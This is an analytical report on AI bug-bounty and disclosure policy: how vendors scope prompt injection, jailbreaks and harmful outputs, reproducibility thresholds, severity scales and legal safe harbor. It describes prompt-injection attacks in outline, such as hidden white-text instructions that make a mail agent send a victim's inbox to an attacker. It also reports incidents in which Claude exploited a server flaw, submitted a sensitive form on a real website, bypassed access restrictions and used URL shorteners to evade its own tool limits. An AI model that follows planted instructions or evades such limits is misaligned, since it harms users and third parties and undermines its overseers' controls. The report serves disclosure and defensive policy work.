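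The numbers are small, and a zero under "excluded" doesn't mean every vendor accepts the flaw. Of the 48 policies that mention AI, no more than 14 take a position on prompt injection. The categories also overlap. An injection that exposes a customer's files could count as prompt injection, data access or data leakage, depending on the vendor's wording. "Harmful or insecure output" seems to combine two very different problems, offensive text and text that an application runs as code without checking. That may be one reason vendors split so evenly on it.

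Vendors gave several reasons for their exclusions. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the supposed attack was expected model behavior. Five said finders couldn't reproduce the problem consistently. Four considered the risk low, including GitHub, which called accepting it a trade-off between security and usability. Two, including OpenAI, said they couldn't patch the problem directly.

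Lack of impact is the soundest of these reasons because it concerns what an attacker could do. "Expected behavior" is much weaker. Any informed vendor now expects language models to follow planted instructions some of the time, but a customer whose mail leaks as a result is still harmed. Difficulty of patching is a reason to allow more time for a repair, but it doesn't make the report less useful. The vendor may be able to block the effect in another layer, for example by requiring approval before the agent writes to a new address.

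Piao and colleagues also sorted all 264 vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive** (46 vendors) covers those that address AI flaws and take steps to receive reports. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage reports and explain what they want. The 29 with no separate AI guidance belong here too, as do the eight that take AI reports only through side channels.
- **Silent** (115 vendors) covers those that have a policy or contact but haven't updated it for AI. For 49 of them, the bounty platform's form has categories for AI vulnerabilities, so a finder can select "prompt injection" without knowing whether the vendor accepts it.
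- **Restrictive** (103 vendors) covers those that refuse AI reports or have no channel.

The last label is misleading, since 96 of the 103 vendors have no reporting channel at all and only seven explicitly reject AI reports. One of the seven is Tripadvisor, whose December 2018 exclusion was the earliest mention of AI that the team found in any policy. Another, the bank Nubank, describes its exclusion of applications based on language models as temporary.

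### Do AI flaws need terms of their own?

Piao and colleagues describe two positions. One is that existing policies already fit, because a vendor should care about a flaw's effect, whatever technique the attacker used. A leak of customer data is a vulnerability whether the attacker typed a database command or hid instructions in a document. On this view, AI differs because people expect vendors to prevent harmful content as well as break-ins, whereas nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the grammar of an abusive letter. The spell-checker comparison is less convincing for a product that writes the letter itself.

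The counts seem to support this position. When vendors described AI flaws by their security effect, such as access to data, they accepted them in 29 of 32 mentions. They accepted flaws in 40 of 58 mentions that named an attack on a model, such as prompt injection or poisoning, and in 25 of 50 that concerned features such as generated content. But a category like "unauthorized data access" contains only harmful cases by definition, while "prompt injection" also includes harmless tricks. The difference shows how vendors think about scope, but not whether one way of writing a policy brings in better reports.

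The other position is that AI flaws need their own terms, because they are harder to reproduce and retraining a model might not remove the weakness. Some vendors already direct AI reports to a separate address, which suggests that they see handling these reports as a different kind of work.

A prompt injection that leaks mail is a good test of which parts and which flaws belong in scope. Google's examples of qualifying bugs include nearly the same case, according to OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. In Google's example, an injected prompt summarizes someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. At DocuQuery, the attacker would send a customer a message with instructions in white text on a white background. When the customer later asked the agent to summarize the inbox, the agent would read the hidden text, collect the week's mail and send it to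 the attacker.

If DocuQuery defines its scope by effect, it accepts this report because a stranger obtained private mail. It can reject a report from someone who typed the same instructions into her own session and received her own mail, because she gained no new access. If it instead defines scope by technique, accepting "prompt injection" puts the harmless report in scope too. Excluding "content issues with model prompts and responses", as Anthropic does, could be read to exclude the leak, because the attack arrives through a prompt.

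Press coverage of Google's program shows how confusing technique names can be. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported in October 2025 that prompt injections were out of scope. Yet OODA Loop listed examples from the same program that include the mail leak and a planted prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door. Google most likely excludes injections that only change what the model writes and accepts those that expose data or cause a harmful action.

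Defining scope by effect still leaves practical questions about the mail leak. A finder needs to know whether she may plant text in a test mailbox, how often the attack must succeed, and whether it still counts if the customer has to click something. An ordinary web policy covers none of these. DocuQuery would probably do best to accept or reject reports based on the flaw's effect and to write AI-specific rules for testing and evidence.

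### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and its 50% rule

OpenAI long resisted paying for flaws in its models, arguing that they are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly" (quoted by Piao and colleagues). On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It runs alongside the existing Security Bug Bounty, and staff can move reports between the two.

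OpenAI's new program covers risks from agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account controls such as bans and anti-automation checks. Reports of access to data or features beyond a user's permissions go to the security program. Jailbreaks are outside the public program, though OpenAI runs private campaigns for some of them. The program may still pay for flaws outside its categories if they have a direct path to user harm and a discrete fix, the latter reflecting the older concern about fixability.

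The main category for agents resembles the mail leak. An attacker's text must hijack a victim's agent, such as ChatGPT Agent, and make it perform a harmful action or leak sensitive information. The finder must be able to reproduce the behavior at least 50% of the time.

A threshold is sensible because a language model may do something strange once in a thousand attempts, and engineers can't spend days waiting for it to happen again. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many attempts a finder should make, and the result depends heavily on that number.

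Suppose a hijack works half the time and the finder tries it ten times. If the attempts are independent, 638 of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences of success and failure contain five or more successes, so she has about a 62% chance of reaching the threshold. A flaw that just meets the rule would therefore appear to fail it more than a third of the time. If an engineer at the vendor then makes ten attempts of his own, the chance that both of them reach five successes is only about 39%.

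The next table gives the probability of meeting a 50% threshold for several true success rates and numbers of attempts.

| True success rate | 5 or more of 10 | 10 or more of 20 | 50 or more of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 40% | 37% | 24% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 59% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 87% | 98% |
| 70% | 95% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

With 100 attempts, the test distinguishes very well between a flaw that appears 40% of the time and one that appears 60% of the time, but with ten attempts it often fails to tell them apart. For a flaw that appears exactly 50% of the time, the result stays close to a coin toss regardless of the number of attempts.

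Ten attempts also leave room for selective reporting. A flaw that works 30% of the time reaches five successes in about 15% of batches. A finder who runs five batches has a 56% chance of getting at least one that appears to qualify, and can submit only the best. She might do this without dishonesty, by adjusting her test setup after each poor batch and treating the earlier ones as practice.

A low success rate can also be dangerous. If planted text hijacks an agent 5% of the time, an attacker who sends it to 1,000 customers would expect to compromise about 50 of them. If one customer's agent reads 20 such messages, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%, again assuming independence. OpenAI's threshold may be reasonable for deciding which reports to pay for, but it would be a poor one for deciding which reports an unpaid program accepts.

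DocuQuery could instead ask the finder to choose a number of attempts in advance, perhaps 20, and report every result with the time and model version. It would then judge severity by the success rate. Google's earlier abuse program similarly set rewards with a grid that combined impact and probability. A high-impact, low-probability report could still earn $1,337, compared with up to $13,337 when both were high. Google rated probability by what an attacker needed beforehand and whether the victim would notice, but a success rate would fit into the same grid.

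Repeated attempts matter less when a single success is conclusive. If the finder puts a random 20-digit number in one test account and the assistant repeats it in another, the match can't plausibly be a coincidence, so it proves the leak. Further attempts would only show how often the leak happens.

### Google, Microsoft and Anthropic compared

Google launched its dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025, after paying more than $430,000 for AI-related reports under earlier rules. It defines an AI issue broadly. Interaction with a language model or another generative AI system must be integral to the vulnerability or abuse, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Qualifying categories include rogue actions, theft of sensitive data, help with phishing, and model theft.

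| Finding | Google | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text makes the AI leak another user's data | Accepts | Accepts, and rates it Critical if the victim need not click anything | Policy doesn't name it, but Anthropic has paid for such a report |
| Jailbreak in the finder's own session | Excludes from rewards | Excludes from rewards, but takes harmful content reports through the same portal | Excludes, with a separate mailbox |
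| Theft of a confidential model | Accepts | Accepts, and rates it Critical | Policy doesn't name it |

Microsoft comes closest to defining scope entirely by effect. It rates an injection as Critical if an attacker can take another user's data or perform privileged actions without that user doing anything. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops to Important. For copied models and extracted training data, the rating depends on how confidential the information is. Microsoft doesn't assign severity ratings to harmful content. Staff decide case by case whether to investigate it, considering the depth of the response and whether the information was already available.

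The Copilot bounty applies these ratings to a detailed list of assets, including Copilot in browsers, in Windows and on WhatsApp. Microsoft excludes injections that affect only the attacker. Payment also depends on the type of vulnerability Microsoft assigns, with top rewards of $8,000 for "inference manipulation", which includes prompt injection, $12,000 for information disclosure and $30,000 for code injection. A report that fits several types earns the highest award among them, so someone who reports an injection that leaks mail may earn more by also describing the data she obtained.

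Microsoft asks finders to report vulnerabilities in an OpenAI model directly to OpenAI, so finders have to work out whether the flaw is in the model or in Copilot.

Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 covers vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code and excludes issues with model content and responses. It doesn't mention prompt injection, which can involve both, so Anthropic's payments are a better guide to whether it accepts such reports. Aonan Guan hid instructions in places that coding agents read on GitHub, such as the titles of proposed code changes, and got the agents to reveal secrets. Anthropic, Google and GitHub all paid for these reports, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. A finder who read only Anthropic's exclusion of model responses might not have submitted one.

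Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic says publicly that it is working on a general fix for ways to bypass this request. It still accepts reports of bypasses but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates, so researchers can decide whether another example is worth their time.

### Effects of a mode the user switched on

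Claude Code also has a mode that lets it edit files without asking each time. In that mode it can change any file in its working folder, and other software on the computer may later run some of those files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who switched the mode on and doesn't count it as a vulnerability.

The exclusion is reasonable when the user asks for a change and the agent makes a bad one. People turn on automatic editing to avoid approving every step, and a vendor can't treat each regrettable edit as a security report. The exclusion is less convincing when an attacker plants instructions in a file that the agent reads. The user agreed to automatic edits for her own requests, and she may not have realized that an attacker could use the same permission. Anthropic's wording doesn't distinguish between these cases.

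Microsoft similarly excludes Copilot vulnerabilities that depend on user configuration. In a bounty event for Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026, it also excluded flaws in agents that users had designed insecurely. These exclusions make sense if a customer gives an agent too much access despite a clear warning. But if many customers make the same mistake, the cause may be the setup screen or a default setting, which only the vendor can change.

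DocuQuery can address this by excluding effects that its documentation clearly describes and that need no action by an attacker. It should accept reports of outsiders exploiting a permission the user granted, and of missing or misleading warnings. Anthropic already pays $100, at its discretion, for reports that lead it to describe a risk in its documentation.

### Agents that act on other people's systems

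The programs described so far mostly protect the vendor and its users, but an agent can also harm someone who has never used the product. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to evade limits in its own web-fetching tool.

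Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic judged the real-world effect minimal and cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

The URL shortener incident fits an ordinary scope because Claude got around a limit that Anthropic had set. The other incidents fit badly. An agent can submit a false form without any outside attacker, stolen customer data or fault in the vendor's servers, so a policy limited to infrastructure and code would probably exclude such a case. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty explicitly covers agents that perform disallowed actions at scale on OpenAI's own website. Other harmful actions by its agents, including those on other websites, qualify only if the harm is plausible and material.

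Vendors have some reason to hesitate. Website owners already complain about automated traffic, and a broad invitation could bring in thousands of reports about agents that merely loaded a page. The user may have ordered the action, which would make it misuse and not necessarily a flaw in the agent. A website's logs also may not show which company's agent visited.

The case for accepting such reports is stronger. Anthropic found these incidents in its own tests and internal use, where it could examine what Claude had done. When a customer's agent files a false permit application, the clerk who receives it may be the only person who notices. Without a suitable channel, she would have to complain through sales or customer support. The incidents Anthropic found had minimal effect, but the same behavior could do far more damage on a different website.

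DocuQuery can accept these reports without permitting finders to test for the behavior on live websites. It can authorize research on its own systems, but it can't give a finder permission to release an agent on a city government's server. OpenAI similarly requires tests of Model Context Protocol connections to follow the terms of any third party involved. A finder who wants to reproduce the false application should build a copy of the form on a server she controls.

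DocuQuery's policy could therefore accept reports from anyone whose system its agent has entered, changed or misled, including people who aren't customers. Reporters would provide the web address, the time and the text or command that the agent sent. With those details, DocuQuery could find the session in its logs and check whether the agent acted on a user's order, because of planted text, or without either.

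## Where should jailbreaks and harmful outputs be reported?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block, such as malware or instructions for making a weapon. The finder usually can't point to anything like a break-in, because she hasn't seen another person's data or bypassed a login. In Piao and colleagues' sample, most policies that take a position on jailbreaks exclude them. Someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent may therefore learn from the policy only that the security team doesn't want the report.

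### Why vendors exclude them

DocuQuery fixed the contract leak by adding one permission check, but no single change fixes a model's weakness to jailbreaks, because people can phrase the same request in endless ways. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Google gives a similar reason for keeping jailbreaks out of its disclosure programs, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute Google's reason in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, saying that some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

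Vassilev's proof rules out a complete defense, but vendors can still act on individual reports. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reportedly got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic then trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks dangerous ones. According to Resilient Cyber, the classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, verified this. That figure doesn't cover new techniques, but software companies also patch vulnerabilities one at a time and still take reports.

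A jailbreak can endanger people who have never used the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, to get help with weapons and with planning attacks. Vendors point out that a jailbreak affects only the session of the person who uses it, which in their view makes it similar to a prompt injection that only gets a user her own mail. But if a policy defines scope by effect, it has to include effects on outsiders, or it will leave out the most dangerous cases.

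Severity is the hardest of the three problems. An engineer can see that one customer has read another's contract, but she probably can't tell whether two pages of chemistry would help someone make a weapon or are just wrong. People who agree on the facts also disagree about how serious they are. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described techniques that worked on most of the leading chatbots with almost the same wording. CERT rated them low severity on their own, but warned that a motivated attacker could use them to get material on weapons, phishing and malware.

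DeepSeek, a Chinese model provider, told CERT that it considered the finding a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability". CERT's page lists no statement from the other six companies CERT notified, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But CERT also wrote there that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services, so more companies probably responded than the list shows.

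These are good reasons to handle jailbreaks differently from website vulnerabilities, but vendors should still provide somewhere to report them. A finder can't safely post a powerful jailbreak on social media, because other people could use it before the vendor reacts. If the vendor offers no private route, she can keep quiet, publish anyway or look for a personal contact at the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both test models professionally, say they have needed personal contacts to get findings to the right team.

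### A button, a mailbox or a program

AI companies currently handle these reports in three ways. Some exclude jailbreaks and leave users with a general feedback button, some provide a separate safety mailbox, and a few run a dedicated program. The table shows Anthropic's biology program as of May 2026 and the other routes as Barton-Cooper and Gleave found them by August.

| Route | Who can use it | What the finder gets back | Main weakness |
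|---|---|---|---|
| Google's feedback button | Any user | No acknowledgment | Records one answer, with no place to explain the method |
| SpaceXAI's safety mailbox | Anyone | An automated reply, in the one published case | The finder can't tell whether anyone acted |
| OpenAI's private biology campaigns | Accepted applicants | A grade and possibly a reward | Finders can't see how OpenAI grades reports |
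| Anthropic's biology program | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Finders can't see how Anthropic grades reports |
| Anthropic's cyber program | Anyone | A review, without payment | Covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting route. Users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", or they can fill in a legal form explaining why the content is unlawful in their country. Google warns on the form that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. The thumbs-down button suits quick complaints about a single answer, but it is a poor way to report a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests, because the important information is the method and not any one answer.

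An email address at least lets people describe how a jailbreak works. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excludes model issues from its bounty and directs people who find them to a safety address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed that address about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Neither SpaceXAI nor Google appears to have responded publicly to the article.

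This is one report, described only by its sender, and SpaceXAI's staff may have read it and fixed the problem without telling them. Even so, a company that receives such a claim should have a person write back, at least to ask for the redacted parts. To an outsider, the mailbox was no better than the bare security contact that left the consultant waiting in the Hartmann case.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to such silence. Acknowledging a report creates a record that the company knew about the danger, which a victim's lawyers could later use. As evidence that liability worries AI companies, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that OpenAI supported a bill in April 2026 to limit liability for mass harm, then withdrew its support. But OpenAI runs a jailbreak program and SpaceXAI doesn't, so the example does little to explain the difference between them. A small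 or badly organized safety team would produce the same silence.

The dedicated programs concentrate on a few severe harms. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers universal jailbreaks that bypass its classifiers and extract detailed information about biological threats. People apply through HackerOne, and those accepted receive free access to a version of the latest model and a set of harmful biology questions that their jailbreak should get the model to answer. They can submit at any time. Anthropic pays more for more detailed and accurate answers, which it judges using an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion". Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, as in OpenAI's campaigns.

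Anthropic's newer cyber program is much more open. Anyone can report a jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing such an agreement, and finders may send the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the program just after the US government restricted Fable 5 over its cyber abilities. That is plausible, but a company also has more reason for secrecy in biology, because software makers can patch a vulnerability once it becomes known, while no equivalent patch can protect people from a published recipe for a pathogen.

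The need for secrecy supports vetting people who receive the test questions, but not people who report jailbreaks. Someone who has stumbled on a biology jailbreak already has the dangerous information, so Anthropic gains nothing by asking her to apply before she reports it. The company could keep its paid testing closed and still accept biology reports from anyone.

Anthropic's general disclosure policy lists a mailbox for jailbreaks, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a finder outside the bounty programs has nowhere safe to disclose a jailbreak directly to developers is too strong for that company. It is less clear how well this mailbox works. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) describes a researcher who says that the company marked his jailbreak report as resolved, that the same prompts still worked when he tried them again, and that nobody answered his messages about it. Only his account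 supports the claim, and the site published the story under the byline "newsbot". Vendors can avoid this kind of dispute with fairly little effort by rerunning the reported prompts before closing a case and again after each model update.

Nobody has shown that a dedicated program makes a model harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that Gleave runs, estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held in this test. The two companies with jailbreak programs did better, but they may simply spend more on safeguards of every kind, and four models are too few to separate these explanations. Barton-Cooper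 and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### What a company should have in place first

In September 2025, two British agencies, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute, published the most practical advice on such programs. The institute's version is titled *From bugs to bypasses*. They call a jailbreak a safeguard bypass and distinguish safeguard bypass disclosure programs from bounty programs. Their advice draws on the NCSC's research and on the institute's experience of testing frontier models and judging a public contest in attacking AI agents.

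The agencies want a company to have mature security management and an ordinary disclosure process before it invites jailbreak reports. Otherwise, staff might not handle the reports properly, according to Rowe's summary of the point in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*. The NCSC's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit v2* covers the basics, starting with a dedicated address or web form. SpaceXAI had such an address, but Barton-Cooper's experience suggests that the process behind it was missing or overloaded.

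Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the agencies' principles for the program. The company should define the scope clearly enough that participants know what counts as success. Anthropic's biology questions, for example, give finders a concrete target. The company should also review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before launch, so that it doesn't pay outsiders to rediscover them.

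Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each conversation a unique ID and letting users copy and share it. Exact prompts matter more for jailbreaks than for most vulnerabilities, since a small change in wording can affect whether the safeguard works.

The agencies warn that sorting the reports may take a lot of work and that running a program doesn't automatically make a model safer. They also leave several questions open, including how to judge severity without knowing where a customer will deploy the model, what to offer participants, and how companies should cooperate when a jailbreak works on several models. The advice reflects the judgment of two experienced organizations, but they had little evidence from finished programs to base it on.

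DocuQuery doesn't train its own model, and its staff couldn't judge whether a set of chemical instructions would work, so it has little reason to start its own program. It can add a "harmful output" option to its existing report form, attach the conversation ID automatically, and send serious cases to the model provider. The form should ask finders to redact dangerous details until someone requests them, because weapon instructions shouldn't be stored in a support queue. A single form, like Microsoft's, also makes it easier for finders to know where to report a problem they can't classify.

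### Flaws instead of vulnerabilities

An AI product can give harmful answers without being jailbroken. DocuQuery's assistant might invent a payment deadline in reply to an ordinary question, or consistently misread contracts written in Polish. These errors don't involve an attack, so neither a vulnerability program nor a jailbreak program has an obvious place for reports about them.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a process for reporting flaws. The vendor first publishes an extended model card, which describes what the model is for and how it should behave. A finder can then report behavior that departs from this description, even if it doesn't breach security. The proposal also includes automated checks of reports, a scope that can grow as people discover new kinds of problem, and an independent panel to settle disputes between finder and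 vendor.

The model card limits which reports a vendor can reject as "expected behavior." If DocuQuery states in its card that its assistant takes dates only from the customer's documents, an invented deadline is clearly a flaw, and the company can't dismiss it as something language models do. But the vendor writes the card, and a cautious legal department could promise so little that almost nothing would count as a departure from it.

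Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarize a related proposal by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and policy. They say many researchers either keep flaws to themselves or tell only one of several affected companies. The proposal includes a standard report form for AI flaws, bounties for flaws as well as vulnerabilities, and a coordination center that would pass each report to everyone concerned. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities put part of the proposal into practice by releasing FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports into CERT's coordination process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome it but note that it depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

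A universal jailbreak and a flattering chatbot call for different treatment, and Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) handles them separately. Transluce is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, so it writes as a finder of flaws rather than a vendor. It counts a reproducible problem as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious actors could soon do concrete harm with it, and a specific, feasible fix exists. The category covers ordinary security holes and a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks and those that unlock offensive cyber or biological abilities. Transluce will generally warn the developer about these before telling the public.

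Transluce calls most other problems with a model's conduct behavioral flaws, including sycophancy, manipulation, hate speech and the sexual grooming of minors. It decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice of these flaws, considering whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public.

The division mostly depends on who would benefit from early publication, and the grooming example shows that it doesn't depend on how bad the harm is. Attackers could use a universal jailbreak as soon as they read about it, so a period of secrecy protects people. If a companion chatbot behaves sexually toward children, parents can protect their children only if they know about it.

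Transluce's requirement of a feasible fix is harder to defend. A universal jailbreak that no current method can block would fall outside the definition of a security vulnerability, even though the policy lists universal jailbreaks as an example of one and secrecy matters more when there is no fix. An exception partly covers this gap by letting Transluce withhold information likely to do more harm than good, especially when nobody can patch the system. A vendor that borrows these categories should treat reports without a fix as more urgent rather than move them to a slower queue.

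### A severity scale for cyber jailbreaks

On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and access returned on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government acted because of a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reportedly found. Anthropic considered it a borderline case involving routine defensive work, while the government saw a national security risk, and they had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic promised to develop a common scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, along with a shared response playbook.

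In early July Anthropic published a draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Public scanners or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth: how many targets and kinds of attack it works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works across many kinds of attack |
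| Ease of weaponization: how much effort turns the known technique into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily attackers can get the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines the level: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. The assessor can raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include an especially dangerous output, the lack of a quick fix, and the possibility of combining the jailbreak with another known weakness.

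*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a harmless database attack taken from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

Anthropic explains capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a widely used Java logging tool. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the vulnerability. The same finding would have been rated higher in December 2021, when Log4Shell became public, if the model had made it before any other tool could, because attackers would have gained a great deal.

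Comparing a model with the available alternatives is a sensible way to rate the danger a jailbreak adds, but the rating can be a poor measure of whether the safeguard worked. If the alternatives include other companies' models with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of a well-protected model is rated less severe whenever a rival releases a model that is easy to break.

Discoverability also causes a problem if a vendor uses the same score to set rewards. A discovery scores lower if its finder reports it privately and keeps the method secret than if she publishes it. This accurately reflects the immediate risk, but the vendor would pay careful finders less, so it should base any payment on the other three criteria.

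### When vendors grade reports about themselves

Companies like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, and every jailbreak they accept as critical weakens that claim. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that vendors still grade jailbreak reports themselves, often by rubrics outsiders can't read, so one company's top-severity finding may barely interest another. FAR.AI's staff have had companies listen to a finding and then dispute its severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave aren't neutral, since both submit such findings, but the conflict of interest they describe exists regardless of who points it out.

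Ordinary software vendors also grade the reports they receive, but their judgment is easier to check because a finder who disagrees can eventually publish the vulnerability and let others test it. In a closed biology program like Anthropic's, the company writes the rubric, applies it and controls whether anyone else sees the report, so a finder who thinks her jailbreak was underrated has nobody to appeal to.

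The draft CJS scale improves on this by making the criteria public. It also forbids lowering the calculated level, but this helps less than it seems to because the vendor still assigns the scores that produce the level. The most important criterion is capability gain, which happens to favor Anthropic's side of the June dispute. Anthropic's tests had shown that weaker models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce what Fable 5 did in the report that led to the suspension, so the jailbreak would probably have scored low. The criterion may well be correct, but a government that disagreed with Anthropic in June has some reason to want someone else to maintain the scale.

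Resilient Cyber proposes moving it to an independent industry body, preferably OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software security risks. OWASP is already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The article's author helped found that project, along with people from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, so the move would reduce the vendors' influence without removing it.

The article's other criticism, that the four criteria leave out what the model can reach, would apply wherever the scale was kept. The same jailbreak is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot but an emergency in an agent that controls a company's servers. The older Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, has the same limitation. US federal agencies relied on it for years to set repair deadlines, until a government directive replaced it with a method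 that includes circumstances such as whether attackers are already using the vulnerability. DocuQuery could start with the model provider's CJS level, but its engineers would have to add what the agent can do with customers' mail.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an outside clearinghouse to receive jailbreaks, grade them and notify every affected company. That would take money, secure facilities and the vendors' agreement. For now, they propose that vendors publish a rubric detailed enough for a biologist or security expert to apply, and let finders appeal to such an expert. Company leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert and publish how often they did so. Only disputed reports would need outside review, so this would cost much less than grading every report independently, and a vendor that grades fairly would have few such decisions to publish.

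## What should safe harbor promise, and what can it not promise?

The consultant in the Hartmann case had only a security contact, and she could not confirm the leak without deliberately trying to obtain a stranger's data. The protection from a safe harbor clause would have depended on its exact wording and on who else could act against her.

### Computer misuse and copyright law

Computer misuse laws often make no exception for people who mean well. In January 2024 a German court fined a freelance programmer €3,000 under such a law, and a higher court later upheld the fine. While tracing a fault for a client, he had used a password he found in another company's software to reach a database that also held data from other businesses. The software company complained to the police. The consultant is in a similar position because she also came across other people's data while doing her job.

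In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows criminal charges and private lawsuits. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge people under the act for good-faith security research. That policy still stood in January 2026, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The policy applies only to federal prosecutors, so a state prosecutor can still bring charges and a company can still sue. The department could also withdraw it without asking Congress.

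The department's definition of good-faith research covers testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way that avoids harm. Testing for the contract leak fits this definition, but testing whether an assistant misreads Polish contracts may not. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had pressed the department for guidance on AI and, when it got none, wrote a clause for companies to adopt.

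The gap is probably smaller than it sounds. Someone who asks the assistant about Polish contracts from her own account is entitled to use the service. Under the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, an improper purpose doesn't by itself turn permitted access into a federal crime. Her risk is much greater if she reaches data the system should have kept from her.

Copyright law creates a second risk. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical protections on copyrighted works, which could include the encryption on a model file inside a phone app. Security researchers have an exemption, and in 2024 AI researchers asked for one covering work on bias, safety and trustworthiness. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner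 supported the request.

The Librarian of Congress, who decides on these exemptions every three years, refused the request that October. The Copyright Office had advised that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms and not from section 1201. The exemptions from that round run until October 2027.

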